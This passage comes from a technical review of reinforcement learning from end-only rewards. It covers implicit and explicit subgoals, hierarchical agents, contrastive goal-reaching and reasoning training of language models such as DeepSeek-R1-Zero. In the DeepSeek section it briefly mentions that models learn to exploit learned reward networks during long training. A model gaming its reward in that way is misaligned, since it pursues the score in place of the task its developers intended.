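This definition doesn't always match the ordinary idea of a necessary step. In a task with four agents, a state includes the positions of all four, so an agent can complete the same step in many different states. The smallest cut may then be elsewhere, such as at the start.

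Molinghen and Lenaerts tested learning on a grid with four agents and three coloured laser beams. An agent can safely block a beam of its own colour so that the others can pass, but it dies if it walks into a beam of another colour. Collecting a gem or reaching an exit gives a reward of 1, while a death gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode. The team has to cross the beams to finish, but crossing them gives no reward. Because agents are rewarded for gems along the way, this is not a pure end-only reward either.

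The researchers compared three standard methods for training teams of agents with two methods that look for subgoals. MASER chooses subgoals from past experience according to their expected return, while HAVEN uses a high-level policy to assign subgoals to the agents. After four million steps, neither had done better than VDN, a standard baseline that adds up the agents' separate value estimates. The researchers suggest that both methods can find subgoals only if those subgoals bring some reward. When the researchers rewarded the agents for crossing the beams, agents trained with each of the five methods learned to complete the task.

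The timing of the reward also mattered. On a smaller map with two beams, Molinghen and Lenaerts rewarded the team the first time each agent crossed each beam, and delayed this reward by zero to four steps. They used the method of reward shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged. VDN learned much faster with an immediate reward than without the reward, and its results improved as the delay shortened. The number of rewards was the same for every delay, so their frequency cannot explain why shorter delays worked better.

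They conclude that no existing method overcomes the problem, but their experiments do not justify such a broad claim. All five methods they tested explored with ε-greedy, and none used a novelty bonus or an archive like Go-Explore's. Their results do show that a method designed to discover subgoals may miss the important ones if it has to learn from rewards which ones matter.

Designers can avoid the problem by rewarding every necessary step. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner et al., 2025) describes DreamerV3, which learned to obtain a diamond in the video game Minecraft without human examples. The task requires a long sequence of gathering and crafting. DreamerV3 learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on imagined experience. In each episode, it earned a reward of 1 the first time it obtained each of 12 items, including a log, a wooden pickaxe,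 iron ore, an iron pickaxe and finally the diamond. It also received small rewards and penalties for changes in health. The 12 items are explicit subgoals that cover most of the route, so the result does not show that DreamerV3 could have found a diamond if only the diamond had earned a reward.

### A robot arm with one goal and no reward

Grasping an object is also a necessary step that usually earns no reward. In *A Single Goal is All You Need* (Liu, Tang and Eysenbach, 2024), a simulated robot arm learned to grasp without any reward, demonstration or subgoal. It received only a goal observation, which is what it would observe if the task were complete. For one task, this was a block in the left-hand bin.

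The method is a small change to contrastive reinforcement learning, which learns from comparisons between states that followed an action and states that did not:

1. The agent attempts to reach the goal and stores the whole episode, whether or not it succeeds.
2. The program picks a state s and an action a from the stored episodes, together with a state that the agent reached some random number of steps later. It also picks unrelated states for comparison.
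3. One network converts the state and action into a list of numbers, φ(s, a). Another converts each possible future state f into a list of the same length, ψ(f). The program multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results to get a score.
4. Training raises the score of the true future state compared with the unrelated ones. If the true state scores 2 and two others score 1 and 0, the true state's share is e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰), or 67%. Training pushes this share towards 100%.
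5. The policy learns to choose actions with a high score for a given target. It practises with many targets taken from stored episodes, but always aims for the one real goal when it collects new data.

With enough training, the score approximates

φ(s, a) · ψ(f) = log [ chance of later reaching f after action a in state s / chance of f among all stored future states ]

A state that is ten times as likely after a particular action as it is in general therefore has a score of about 2.3. The score is a learned measure of closeness, based on which states tend to follow which actions rather than on physical distance. Failed episodes are useful because the agent learns from them how to reach the states it passed through.

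Liu and colleagues tested the method on three tasks with the arm and one maze. The next table compares the average number of attempts before the first success with their tests of an agent acting at random:

| Task | Single-goal agent's first success | Random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a lid on a box | 3,197 attempts | None in 600,000 |
| Moving a block to another bin | 9,329 attempts | None in 600,000 |
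| Inserting a peg into a hole | 15,895 attempts | None in 600,000 |
| Reaching the end of a spiral maze | 11,724 attempts | None in 400,000 |

The arm learned skills in a similar order in all three tasks. It first learned to move its hand to different places, then to nudge and slide the object, and later to pick the object up and move it in a chosen direction. In the block task, the arm learned these skills before it had ever put the block in the correct place. It also did things that did not directly help, such as flipping the lid over or pushing the block far away. Once the arm could reach the goal reliably, it explored less.

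This is behavioural evidence, and the task explains part of the order, because the arm must reach an object before it can grasp it. Still, the early skills could not have come from value spreading back from a success, because the arm had not yet succeeded. The arm also learned different solutions in different training runs. In one, it flicked the block against the wall and into the other bin, and in another it gently lifted the block across.

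### Comparisons with rewards and subgoals

Liu and colleagues compared their agent with others that had more help. Several used soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous movements:

| Method | What the designers added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive learning, one goal | Nothing | High success on all four tasks |
| Contrastive learning, several goals | Easy, medium and hard goals chosen by people | Lower success on all four tasks |
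| SAC | A reward of 1 near the goal | Rarely reached the goal |
| SAC with relabelled goals | The same reward, with states it reached treated as goals | Rarely reached the goal |
| SAC with shaped rewards | Rewards for intermediate progress | Rarely reached the goal |
| RIS | Automatically predicted subgoals halfway to the goal | Had some success in the maze |

SAC's failure with shaped rewards is surprising. Its reward increased during training, so it was learning something, but it didn't learn to finish the tasks. Another algorithm or a better reward might have worked, so this result doesn't show that shaping is useless.

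The contrastive method's measure of closeness is important. When the researchers replaced its two separate networks with one that took the state, action and goal together, exploration with a single goal no longer worked well. Performance also fell when the policy practised only with the final goal instead of many targets. The agent evidently benefits from learning to reach many other states, although its designers care about only one.

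Liu and colleagues had expected the method to fail, because the value estimates for the goal should be meaningless before the first success and nothing in the algorithm explicitly encourages exploration. They write, "we lack a clear theoretical understanding of why it works so effectively". When they gave the agent an impossible goal in a maze in a further test, it seemed to head for the goal but got stuck, and left a fair number of states unexplored.

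### An explanation for the exploration

A year later, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, proposed an explanation. If training works as intended, φ(s, a) equals the average of ψ over the states that follow. The policy's score for the goal g is then

φ(s, a) · ψ(g) = average over future states f of [ ψ(f) · ψ(g) ]

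To maximise this score, the agent seeks out states whose representations are similar to the goal's. The similarity acts as an implicit reward at every step, but it comes from the agent's own networks, not from the environment.

At the start of training, all states have nearly the same representation, so they all resemble the goal. As the agent visits an area without finding the goal, contrastive training has to tell the states there apart. The features they share with the goal do not help with this, so training gradually removes them from the representations. The area becomes less attractive, and the agent moves on to places that still resemble the goal, much as an agent that is optimistic about untested actions would. When the agent reaches the goal, the states along its route have led to the goal, so training makes their representations more similar to the goal's.

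Bastankhah and colleagues reproduced these two phases without neural networks by storing a separate list of numbers for every state of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs. The states the agent visited most became less similar to the goal before the first success and more similar afterwards. When the researchers instead stored an independent similarity for every pair of states, the agent needed about 100 times as much experience. The exploration therefore depends on compact representations that relate many states to one another, but it doesn't require neural networks.

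They also changed an agent's representations in a four-room maze. When they gave a patch of one room the same representation as the goal, the agent visited that room much more often, and made detours to the patch even in episodes when it reached the real goal. When they gave a room the opposite representation, the agent avoided it and found another route. These experiments are strong evidence that similarity to the goal directs the agent's behaviour. But they used simple mazes, so they do not establish that the arm treats grasping as a subgoal in the same way. The theory also assumes that the goal's representation stays fixed while the others change, and it does not guarantee that the agent will explore efficiently.

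### Longer tasks and other tests

Later studies extended the method to deeper networks and to teams of agents. Wang and Bortkiewicz (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, report that deepening the networks to as many as 1,024 layers improved performance by a factor of 2 to 50 and changed the behaviours the agents learned. Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration*, found that teams of agents with a shared goal tried out ways of coordinating in tasks where other methods never succeeded.

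The comparison with shaped rewards depends on the task. In *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation*, Osman, Abramowitz and colleagues (2026) combined contrastive learning with PPO and gave the agents one fixed goal. Their method matched or beat PPO with shaped rewards, which were hand-made to reward intermediate progress, on 12 of 18 tasks. In Connector, a puzzle in which agents have to make connections across a grid, its advantage grew as the task got larger. Both methods succeeded about 91% of the time with 3 agents, but with 23 agents the contrastive method succeeded in 10.7% of attempts and PPO in 0.6%. PPO with shaped rewards did better on tasks with continuous movements. On the single-agent tasks of this kind, the new method also did worse than the earlier contrastive one, so the way it combines contrastive learning with PPO may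 be partly responsible.

Very long tasks seem to need more than a measure of closeness. *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (Park, Son and colleagues, 2026) adds explicit waypoints to contrastive learning. The system represents each state as a point on a sphere and learns a rotation that stands for one stage of a journey. It estimates how many stages separate the current state from the goal and spaces waypoints evenly along the arc between them. Ignoring the rotation, two waypoints on a 60-degree arc would lie at 20 and 40 degrees. The policy aims for the furthest waypoint that seems reachable, and the system replans regularly.

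The system learned to build towers of up to eight cubes without rewards, and towers of five cubes when it had to use a gripper. Ordinary contrastive learning did about as well on a tower of two cubes but fell behind as the towers grew. Versions with a fixed number of waypoints made little progress on the eight-cube tower, so the number had to suit the task. The agents in these experiments trained with a variety of goals, unlike those in the single-goal tests. But Park and colleagues also ran two maze tests with one distant goal throughout, and their system again had the highest success rate. Only two other methods succeeded at all, and one was ordinary contrastive learning.

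### A goal observation and a win signal

In a task with separate, countable states, Liu and colleagues' objective is equivalent to a reward of 1 whenever the agent is in the goal state. The arm's formal objective is therefore almost the same as that of an agent rewarded only at the end, but the arm has more information before its first success. It can compare its observation of the goal with every state it visits, and learn from ordinary experience which states are close to the goal. An agent with only a win signal has no such target to compare states with, and its signal stays at zero until it wins.

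The observation may also contain hints, such as where a block has to end up. The agent still has to work out the intermediate steps without being told how to grasp the block. The arm is therefore good evidence that useful skills can develop without designer-written subgoals, but it does not show that a win-or-lose reward would produce them.

Many goals are also hard to express as a single observation. Checkmate can occur in an enormous number of positions, and a player who aimed for only one of them would miss most chances to win. Designers can sometimes describe the goal by a few features that all winning states share. In each of two multi-agent tasks, Osman and colleagues tried seven goal descriptions of this general kind and, for comparison, seven reward functions. The choice of goal affected performance much less than the choice of reward, and even coarse descriptions worked fairly well,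 but a person still had to write them. An agent that knew only whether it had won could use its first winning state as a goal observation, but it would first have to reach that state without a goal to guide it.

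## Explicit subgoals compared with none

To find out what explicit subgoals add, researchers have to train a hierarchical agent and a flat one on the same task. Most of the famous cases lack this comparison. OpenAI Five was not compared with a hierarchical agent, and Go-Explore combined its waypoints with an archive and saved states, so the effect of the waypoints alone is unclear. On the laser grid, two methods that look for subgoals did no better than a flat one. In other experiments the hierarchical agent clearly outperformed the flat one, and researchers have tried to work out why.

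### Managers, workers and options

A manager-worker agent has two policies. Every so often the manager picks a subgoal, and the worker chooses individual actions to achieve it. The worker receives the subgoal as an extra input and earns a reward for achieving it, while the manager learns from the task's reward. In the key-and-door room, the manager might pick "have the key", and the worker would earn a reward for taking the key.

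The option-critic, which Pierre-Luc Bacon, Jean Harb and Doina Precup introduced in 2017, learns options from the task's reward alone. The designer sets only the number of options. The agent learns a policy for each option, a probability that the option stops in each state, and a controller that chooses among the options. Training adjusts all of these to increase the same return, without extra reward for reaching particular states. The option-critic therefore directly tests whether reward alone produces a hierarchy when the architecture allows one.

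### Why learned options collapse

Kobayashi and colleagues, citing a 2021 survey, write that the option-critic and similar methods tend to fail in practice and often converge to degenerate options. Usually, either a single option runs for the whole episode or every option stops after one step and the controller chooses again, so the agent in effect has no hierarchy.

The return depends only on the agent's actions, so the training objective allows agents to divide the same actions into different options. In the key-and-door room, one agent might use a single option all the way to the exit, another might use "get the key" and then "leave", and a third might pick a new option at every step. All three take the same four actions, so the starting state has the same value, 0.729, for each.

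The objective can even favour short options. Suppose that an option stops with probability β when it reaches the next state, and that the controller then picks the best option available:

value of running an option = reward + γ × [ (1 − β) × value of continuing it + β × value of the best option ]

The best option is never worth less than the current one, so raising β never lowers this value. If continuing is worth 0.80 and another option is worth 0.81, training makes stopping more likely. Value estimates are also noisy, so one of several equally good options will often look slightly better than the current one. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) proves more generally that, in a two-level hierarchy whose controller is optimal for its own way of operating, letting the controller choose again at every step does at least as well as making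 it wait for each option to finish.

When one option takes over, the cause is probably different. An option that does well early gets chosen more often, so it gets more practice and the others fall behind. If it becomes the best option everywhere, the controller can't get more reward by switching to another.

Researchers can discourage rapid switching with a small penalty, but the preference for longer options then comes from the designer. Programs that divide recorded behaviour into units have similar problems. *CompILE* (Kipf, Li and colleagues, 2019) built in an expected segment length, partly to avoid dividing a recording into one-step segments or treating all of it as a single segment.

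A reward for winning doesn't favour a hierarchy over a flat policy that behaves the same way. Any advantage of hierarchy must come from making good behaviour easier to find. An agent that has collapsed to a single option may still have implicit subgoals, since that option can contain a plan like the Sokoban agent's.

### Separating exploration from training

In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) looked for the source of this advantage using four tasks with a simulated four-legged robot. In AntMaze, the robot walks to the end of a U-shaped corridor, and in AntPush, it pushes a block out of the way to reach a target. In AntBlock and AntBlockMaze, it pushes a small block to a target. Hierarchical agents did well on these tasks, while flat agents made hardly any progress.

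The strongest hierarchical agent was HIRO, a manager-worker system. Every ten steps its manager picks a position relative to the robot, and the worker's reward is higher the closer the robot gets to it. The researchers tested four possible reasons for its success:

| Possible benefit | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The manager learns from longer steps, so reward reaches early decisions sooner | Vary the number of steps in each of the manager's training examples | More than one step helped, but longer spans brought no clear further gain |
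| The robot explores by keeping to one goal for several steps | Vary how long the manager keeps each goal while collecting data | Longer goals tended to help on three tasks, but changing the goal at every step still allowed some progress |
| Positions are easier to learn about than forces on joints | Train a flat agent on HIRO's experience | The flat agent did about as well on three tasks |
| Choosing positions at random explores better than moving joints at random | Give flat agents exploration methods modelled on hierarchy | The flat agents became competitive with hierarchical ones |

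The second idea has a simple mathematical basis. A walker that takes 100 steps, each randomly left or right, typically ends about 10 steps from where it started. If it picks a random direction only once every 10 steps, it typically ends about 32 steps away.

In the third and most informative test, Nachum and colleagues trained a "shadow agent", a flat agent that learns from the hierarchical agent's experience instead of exploring for itself. The shadow agent fell behind only in AntMaze, though it should have done much worse if hierarchy mainly made learning easier.

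The shadow agent matched HIRO only when it used multi-step rewards, which add up the rewards from several steps before using a value estimate. Three steps worked best. In the key-and-door example, a three-step update would spread value to three states instead of one after the first success. Multi-step rewards therefore give a flat agent much of the benefit of the manager's longer steps.

Nachum and colleagues conclude that better exploration explains most of the benefit of hierarchy on these tasks. They cite a 2008 study in which Jong and others also identified exploration as a key benefit of options. In that study, the options had to be designed with a great deal of knowledge about the task.

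This evidence supports the claim that a flat policy can represent and learn the solution once it has suitable data. It is weaker support for the claim that explicit subgoals are unnecessary, because a system with explicit subgoals collected the shadow agent's data. All four tasks also used the same robot, and the researchers chose positions as subgoals because positions suit navigation well.

### Rewards that replace a manager

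A subgoal reward can sometimes replace a whole hierarchy. *Feature Control as Intrinsic Motivation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Dilokthanakul, Pawlowski and colleagues, 2017) describes a manager-worker agent for Atari games. Every 100 steps, the manager picked one of 32 visual features that the network had learned, and the worker earned a reward for changing that feature. In the best version, this reward was weighted 25% and the game's own reward 75%. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent matched an earlier manager-worker system with less than a fifth of the experience.

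In November 2017 the researchers added a note to the paper saying that a flat agent with the same kind of mixed reward did as well in Montezuma's Revenge, so the manager's decisions did not seem to contribute much. An earlier experiment in the paper had also suggested that the improvement came from the extra reward rather than the hierarchy. When the researchers removed the reward for changing features but kept the manager, the agent did only about as well as an ordinary flat agent.

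The flat agent still had an explicit subgoal, because the designers gave it a reward for changing features. The note is therefore evidence against the need for a manager but not against the usefulness of subgoal rewards.

The CompILE experiments compare agents with and without explicit subgoals more directly. An agent in a grid world had to visit or pick up three or five objects in a given order. The hierarchical agent could use units of behaviour that CompILE had extracted from demonstrations. With a single reward at the end, it was the only agent that learned the pick-up tasks. A flat agent given the same number of demonstrations did not learn these tasks, so the demonstrations alone do not explain the difference. A flat agent without demonstrations learned only the easiest task, visiting three objects. But when the researchers rewarded every completed step, the flat agent without demonstrations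 learned in the fewest episodes of all.

Hierarchy showed a clearer advantage over fixed extra rewards in a more recent experiment. In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) trained agents on NetHack, a very long dungeon game that, as far as they know, only humans have completed. The task's reward was for revealing new parts of the map, so agents could earn it before the end of the game. A controller set the weights of this reward and four others, such as those for eating and returning to earlier levels, and kept each setting for 1 to 128 steps. A second policy chose the individual actions.

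The hierarchical agent learned more slowly than the others at first, but overtook them after about 5 billion steps and was still ahead at 40 billion. The others included a flat agent whose extra rewards had fixed weights. The hierarchical agent also found one part of the dungeon about twice as often as the next best agent. Players can reach that part only by going back up a level.

To test the common argument that hierarchy helps with long-term reasoning, Matthews and colleagues varied the controller's discount factor, which had little effect. Even with a discount factor close to 0.99, a half-life of about 69 steps, the hierarchical agent beat a flat agent with a half-life of about 1,400 steps. They suggest that the changing weights help by producing more varied exploration. Nachum and colleagues had trained a flat agent on a hierarchical agent's data, but Matthews and colleagues did not,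 so their conclusion rests mainly on ruling out the alternative. They also could not try every combination of fixed weights for the flat agent.

### Reinforcement over internal units

Kobayashi and colleagues provide the strongest evidence in favour of hierarchy. Their networks, trained to imitate experts that visited coloured locations, had come to represent the experts' current destinations. The researchers then used these representations to learn longer tasks from a single reward at the end. They call the method internal reinforcement learning, and it has three stages:

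1. A network learns to predict each next action in the experts' recordings, and the researchers then stop changing it.
2. A second network learns to alter the first one's activations so that it predicts the actions better. During this stage the second network sees each whole recording, including what the expert did later. It learns a set of alterations that correspond to units such as "go to blue", and it learns when to switch between them.
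3. A new policy, which sees only the past, learns by reinforcement which unit to choose. Each choice stays in force until the second network signals a switch.

The researchers tested the method in a grid world and with a simulated four-legged robot:

| | Grid world | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the area | 7 × 7 squares | 4 × 4 squares |
| Colours | 8 | 4 |
| Single action | A move in one of four directions | Forces on eight joints |
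| Length of the recorded tasks | 6 colours | 3 colours |
| Length of the new task | 12 colours | 4 colours |
| Maximum number of steps | 100 | 500 |

The agent received a reward of 1 for visiting all the colours in the right order and 0 otherwise, and visiting a wrong colour ended the episode. Even after learning from the recordings, a network that chose single actions succeeded only about once in a million attempts, which was too rare for reinforcement learning to improve it.

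Choosing among units makes the search much smaller. The 12 colours of the grid task form six pairs, and the recordings contain only four different pairs. An agent that picked pairs at random and carried each one out perfectly would succeed on average once in 4^6, or 4,096, attempts. This is the same kind of reduction as in Korf's arithmetic.

Internal reinforcement learning reached a high success rate on both tasks. The researchers measured the robot's success relative to that of its expert, which itself completed only 70% of the new tasks. None of the alternatives learned within a million episodes:

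| Alternative method | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning over single actions | Almost no successes to learn from |
| Units from CompILE | Success stayed close to zero |
| Both networks trained together | Success stayed close to zero |
| A new choice of unit at every step | Relatively high success at first, but no improvement |

Nachum's explanation does not account for the last alternative, in which the agent explored well enough to succeed sometimes but could not turn its successes into a better policy. Keeping each unit for many steps therefore seems to help with credit assignment as well as exploration. It leaves about six decisions to credit after a success, instead of as many as a hundred.

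Training both networks together caused another collapse. In most of these runs, the system switched once at the beginning and then kept a single unit for the whole recording. Useful units appeared only when the first network finished learning before the second began.

The units were not fully reliable. When the researchers imposed "go to" units on the robot partway through an episode, its success at reaching the chosen colour rose from 23% to 36%. For a transition that never occurred in the recordings, success rose from 10% to 24%.

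These results show that a hierarchy can make a reward given only at the end usable. But the units came from imitating experts, not from the reward, and the researchers had built the tasks out of subgoals. They warn that the large advantage should be interpreted with care because the setting was so controlled. The comparison also included no flat agent with a novelty bonus or an archive like Go-Explore's, so it does not show that the tasks required a hierarchy.

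### Whether more data rescues flat learners

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) tested, on very long tasks, whether hierarchy helps only with exploration, in which case a flat agent with enough good data should not need it. The agents learned offline from datasets of up to roughly a billion recorded steps, so they never had to explore. Many standard methods stopped improving far below the best possible performance, however much data they received.

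The study attributes this mainly to the length of the tasks. Length probably matters because each value estimate depends on the next, so errors accumulate. With no discount, if each of 1,000 one-step updates added an error of 0.001, the first estimate could be wrong by 1, as much as the reward for winning. If each update covered ten steps and added the same error, there would be only 100 updates, and the first estimate could be wrong by 0.1.

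Performance grew with the data again when methods shortened this chain, which is called horizon reduction. Subgoals can do this by breaking the task into shorter stretches, but a flat agent can also do it by using multi-step rewards, as the shadow agent did. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that coverage alone is enough for current methods, but it doesn't show that they need a hierarchy. It also doesn't contradict Jia and colleagues' theorem, which allows the amount of data needed to grow with the length of the episode.

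Shortening the horizon can make good and bad policies indistinguishable. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that this can happen even with unlimited data when a learner uses only segments of a fixed length. Suppose two corridors offer no reward for ten steps, after which one leads to the exit and the other to a dead end. A learner that judged each corridor only by the rewards in its first ten steps could not tell which was better.

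### What hierarchy costs

Even a perfectly trained hierarchy can be worse than the best flat policy. *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification* (Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its theory with an agent that crosses four rooms, collecting treasures on its way to a goal. Each treasure is worth 1, and so is the goal. The agent has a separate policy for reaching each exit, and each policy runs for a fixed number of steps before the controller chooses again.

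Dividing an episode into fixed blocks can lower the reward an agent can earn. Suppose a smaller version has two rooms and 16 steps, divided into two blocks of eight. Collecting the treasure in the first room and leaving takes 10 steps, and reaching the goal in the second room takes another 5. A flat policy can do both in 15 steps and earn 2. The hierarchical agent can't collect the treasure and leave within one block, so it uses the second block to finish leaving and has no block left for reaching the goal. It can earn only 1, either by taking the treasure or by going straight to the goal.

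An agent given explicit subgoals may learn faster than one without them. Jonsson and colleagues prove upper limits on the number of episodes that their hierarchical algorithm and its flat counterpart need. For tasks with sparse rewards and clear goals, the hierarchical algorithm's limit is lower by a factor equal to the number of rooms. Because these are upper limits, they do not show that every flat algorithm must be slower. The proof assumes that the rooms work in the same way and that the agent knows how the task divides into rooms. A flat learner with the same knowledge could presumably combine its experience from different rooms too. The proof also assumes that a nearly optimal way of crossing a room leads to nearly the same place as the optimal one, because otherwise the controller could not predict the results of its choices.

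Matthews and colleagues quote a 2017 result by Fruit and Lazaric that puts the benefit and the cost in one equation. Regret is the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy:

regret after T steps = regret from learning to choose options + T × (best flat reward per step − best reward per step with the options)

Good options reduce the first term, but the second keeps growing for as long as the agent uses them. If a set of options saved an agent 10,000 points during learning but lost it 0.01 points per step, a flat agent would catch up after a million steps.

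Part of the cost comes from commitment, because something unexpected may make another subtask better before the current one is finished. Liu and Jing measured this in a grid world where each step costs 1. They compared a controller that always finishes a subtask with one that chooses again at every step, and varied which of the two ways of acting the controller had trained for:

| Controller trained for | Return when finishing each subtask | Return when choosing at every step |
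|---|---|---|
| Finishing each subtask | −12 | −11 |
| Choosing at every step | −14 | −8 |

Allowing the first controller to switch subtasks before finishing them saves one step on average, and training it to do so saves three more. But a controller trained this way does worst of all if it has to finish each subtask it starts. These figures compare controllers within one fixed hierarchy, so they do not include any loss from having the wrong subtasks.

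Liu and Jing address this problem by making the agent commit to a subtask only where doing so helps. In one of their methods, the agent finishes each subtask while it collects experience, so that it still explores widely. It learns from that experience as though it could choose a subtask again at every step, and after training it does choose at every step.

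## Language models rewarded for the correct final answer

In Kobayashi and colleagues' experiments, a reward at the end became useful only after a network had learned by imitation. Large language models go through the same two stages on a far larger scale. They first learn to predict text, most of it written by people, and developers then train them by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Many of these models break problems into parts and write out the next step before trying it, although their reward depends on the final answer. It is hard to tell how much of this behavior comes from the reward and how much from the text.

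### One reward for a whole solution

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this process in the standard terms of reinforcement learning. The state is the problem plus everything the model has written so far, each action is the next token, and the model is the policy. The reward is typically zero until the end, when a program compares the answer with the correct one or runs tests on the code. The discount factor is usually 1.

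The policy is flat, but anything the model writes becomes part of the state and can influence what it writes next. If the model writes "first find the radius" unprompted and that step guides the rest of the solution, finding the radius is an implicit subgoal.

A widely used training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the method compares them with one another. If attempt i earns the reward r(i), its advantage is

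A(i) = [ r(i) − average reward in the group ] / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0:

| Correct attempts | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

All the tokens in an attempt share the same advantage. Training makes them more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A wrong turn that the model later corrects is therefore reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. Over many attempts, useful steps should appear more often in successes than in failures, and the model learns from that difference.

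PPO, the older method, usually trains a second network to estimate the value of a partial solution, but GRPO does not. AlphaZero's search produced a training target for every move, whereas a language model here gets a single reward for a solution that may run to tens of thousands of tokens. According to Yang and colleagues, methods without a value network dominate current practice, and nearly all methods assign credit from the full return.

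The table also shows that the model learns nothing from a group if every attempt fails. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, about 15% of groups of 16 attempts will contain a success. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, only 0.16% of groups will. The method depends on the model already being able to solve some of the problems, an ability it gets from training on text.

### The reward for DeepSeek-R1-Zero

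The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) write in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that its reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. According to the fuller description in the preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model earned an accuracy reward for a correct answer and an equally weighted format reward for putting its reasoning between two markers. The prompt also told it to reason first and answer afterwards.

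R1-Zero is close to a pure case of learning from an end-only reward. The model earns the format reward for including reasoning of any kind. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so once every attempt in a group has the right format, the format reward cancels out and only the accuracy reward distinguishes the attempts. DeepSeek did not use a trained network to score the reasoning, because it had found that models learn to exploit such networks during long training.

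DeepSeek-R1, the better-known model that DeepSeek developed afterwards, learned from more than a reward for correct answers. Its training also included thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, a reward for keeping to one language, and reward models that scored helpfulness and safety. The language reward made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions also became much longer. Guo and colleagues report that it increasingly checked its work, reflected on its reasoning and explored alternative approaches. At one point in training, its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased, which they call an "aha moment". The behaviours they highlight do not include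 setting subgoals.

DeepSeek did not train R1-Zero on worked solutions between the text-prediction stage and reinforcement learning, but the model had already seen many examples of reasoning. In the preprint's appendix, DeepSeek explains that the original text included a great deal of mathematics and code, and that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek concludes that this exposure allowed the model to produce plausible solutions, and that reinforcement learning could then select and improve the good ones. R1-Zero shows that rewarding the final answer can greatly increase checking and reflection, but the model may have first learned both from the original text.

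### Four habits in the Countdown game

If these habits come from earlier training, models that start with more of them should improve more. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested this with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. From 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, a player can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The researchers looked for four habits in the models' solutions:

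- **Verification:** checking an intermediate result.
- **Backtracking:** noticing that an approach has failed and trying another.
- **Subgoal setting:** proposing an intermediate step on the way to the answer, such as making 8 first.
- **Backward chaining:** working back from the target, for example by looking for a number that divides it.

Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which each have three billion parameters, received the same training for 250 steps. Both began with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only 30%. Before this training, Qwen already showed all four habits more often than Llama, and more often than even a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

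The researchers then taught Llama the missing habits by briefly training it, before reinforcement learning, on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written with instructions to use particular habits. Llama then improved as much as Qwen, even when all the example solutions reached wrong answers. When the examples contained no reasoning, or meaningless filler of the same length, Llama stayed at about 30% to 35%. The benefit therefore came from the habits rather than from correct answers or longer text. Another version of Llama matched Qwen after further training on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text rich in the habits, while a version trained on similar text without them improved little.

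When Llama had learned all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking but weakened subgoal setting and backward chaining. This is the study's most direct evidence on whether rewarding the correct answer encourages subgoals.

The game may be responsible. Four numbers allow at most 3,888 sequences of operations, counting both orders for subtraction and division, so a model may do well enough by trying combinations and checking the results, without a plan. Gandhi and colleagues also expect the useful habits to depend on the task. When Llama had learned only backtracking and subgoal setting, both persisted, so the reward does not always eliminate subgoals. But every set of examples that taught any habit included backtracking, so the study did not test subgoal setting alone.

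Counting how often a habit appears in the text can also miss habits that the model no longer writes out. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing comments such as "which is too high" and tried one combination after another until it found the answer. It was still checking its results, but a count of written checks would have shown a decline. A model could likewise keep using subgoals after it stops writing them down.

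### Phrases that look like planning

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, make a stronger claim: that reinforcement learning produces a hierarchy, with planning at a high level and calculation at a low one. To separate the two, they looked for stock phrases that direct a solution, such as "let's try a different approach". They found these phrases automatically:

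1. Collect every sequence of three to five words from a large set of successful solutions.
2. Group the sequences by meaning, using a network that represents similar phrases by similar lists of numbers.
3. For each group, count the solutions that contain at least one of its phrases.
4. Keep the 20% of groups that appear in the most solutions.

Every token within one of these phrases counts as a planning token, and every other token counts as an execution token. The researchers expect planning phrases to be common across solutions but rare within any single one. The steps they list select only for phrases that are common across solutions, so they may have included some phrases unrelated to planning. Removing 30% of the phrases at random did not change the overall pattern.

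They followed eight language and vision-language models from the Qwen, Llama and MiMO families through training and described two overlapping phases. At first, the models quickly become more confident about execution tokens. A single arithmetic error can ruin a solution, so the models gain much from calculating reliably. Later, their planning phrases become more varied, their solutions grow longer, and their accuracy continues to rise.

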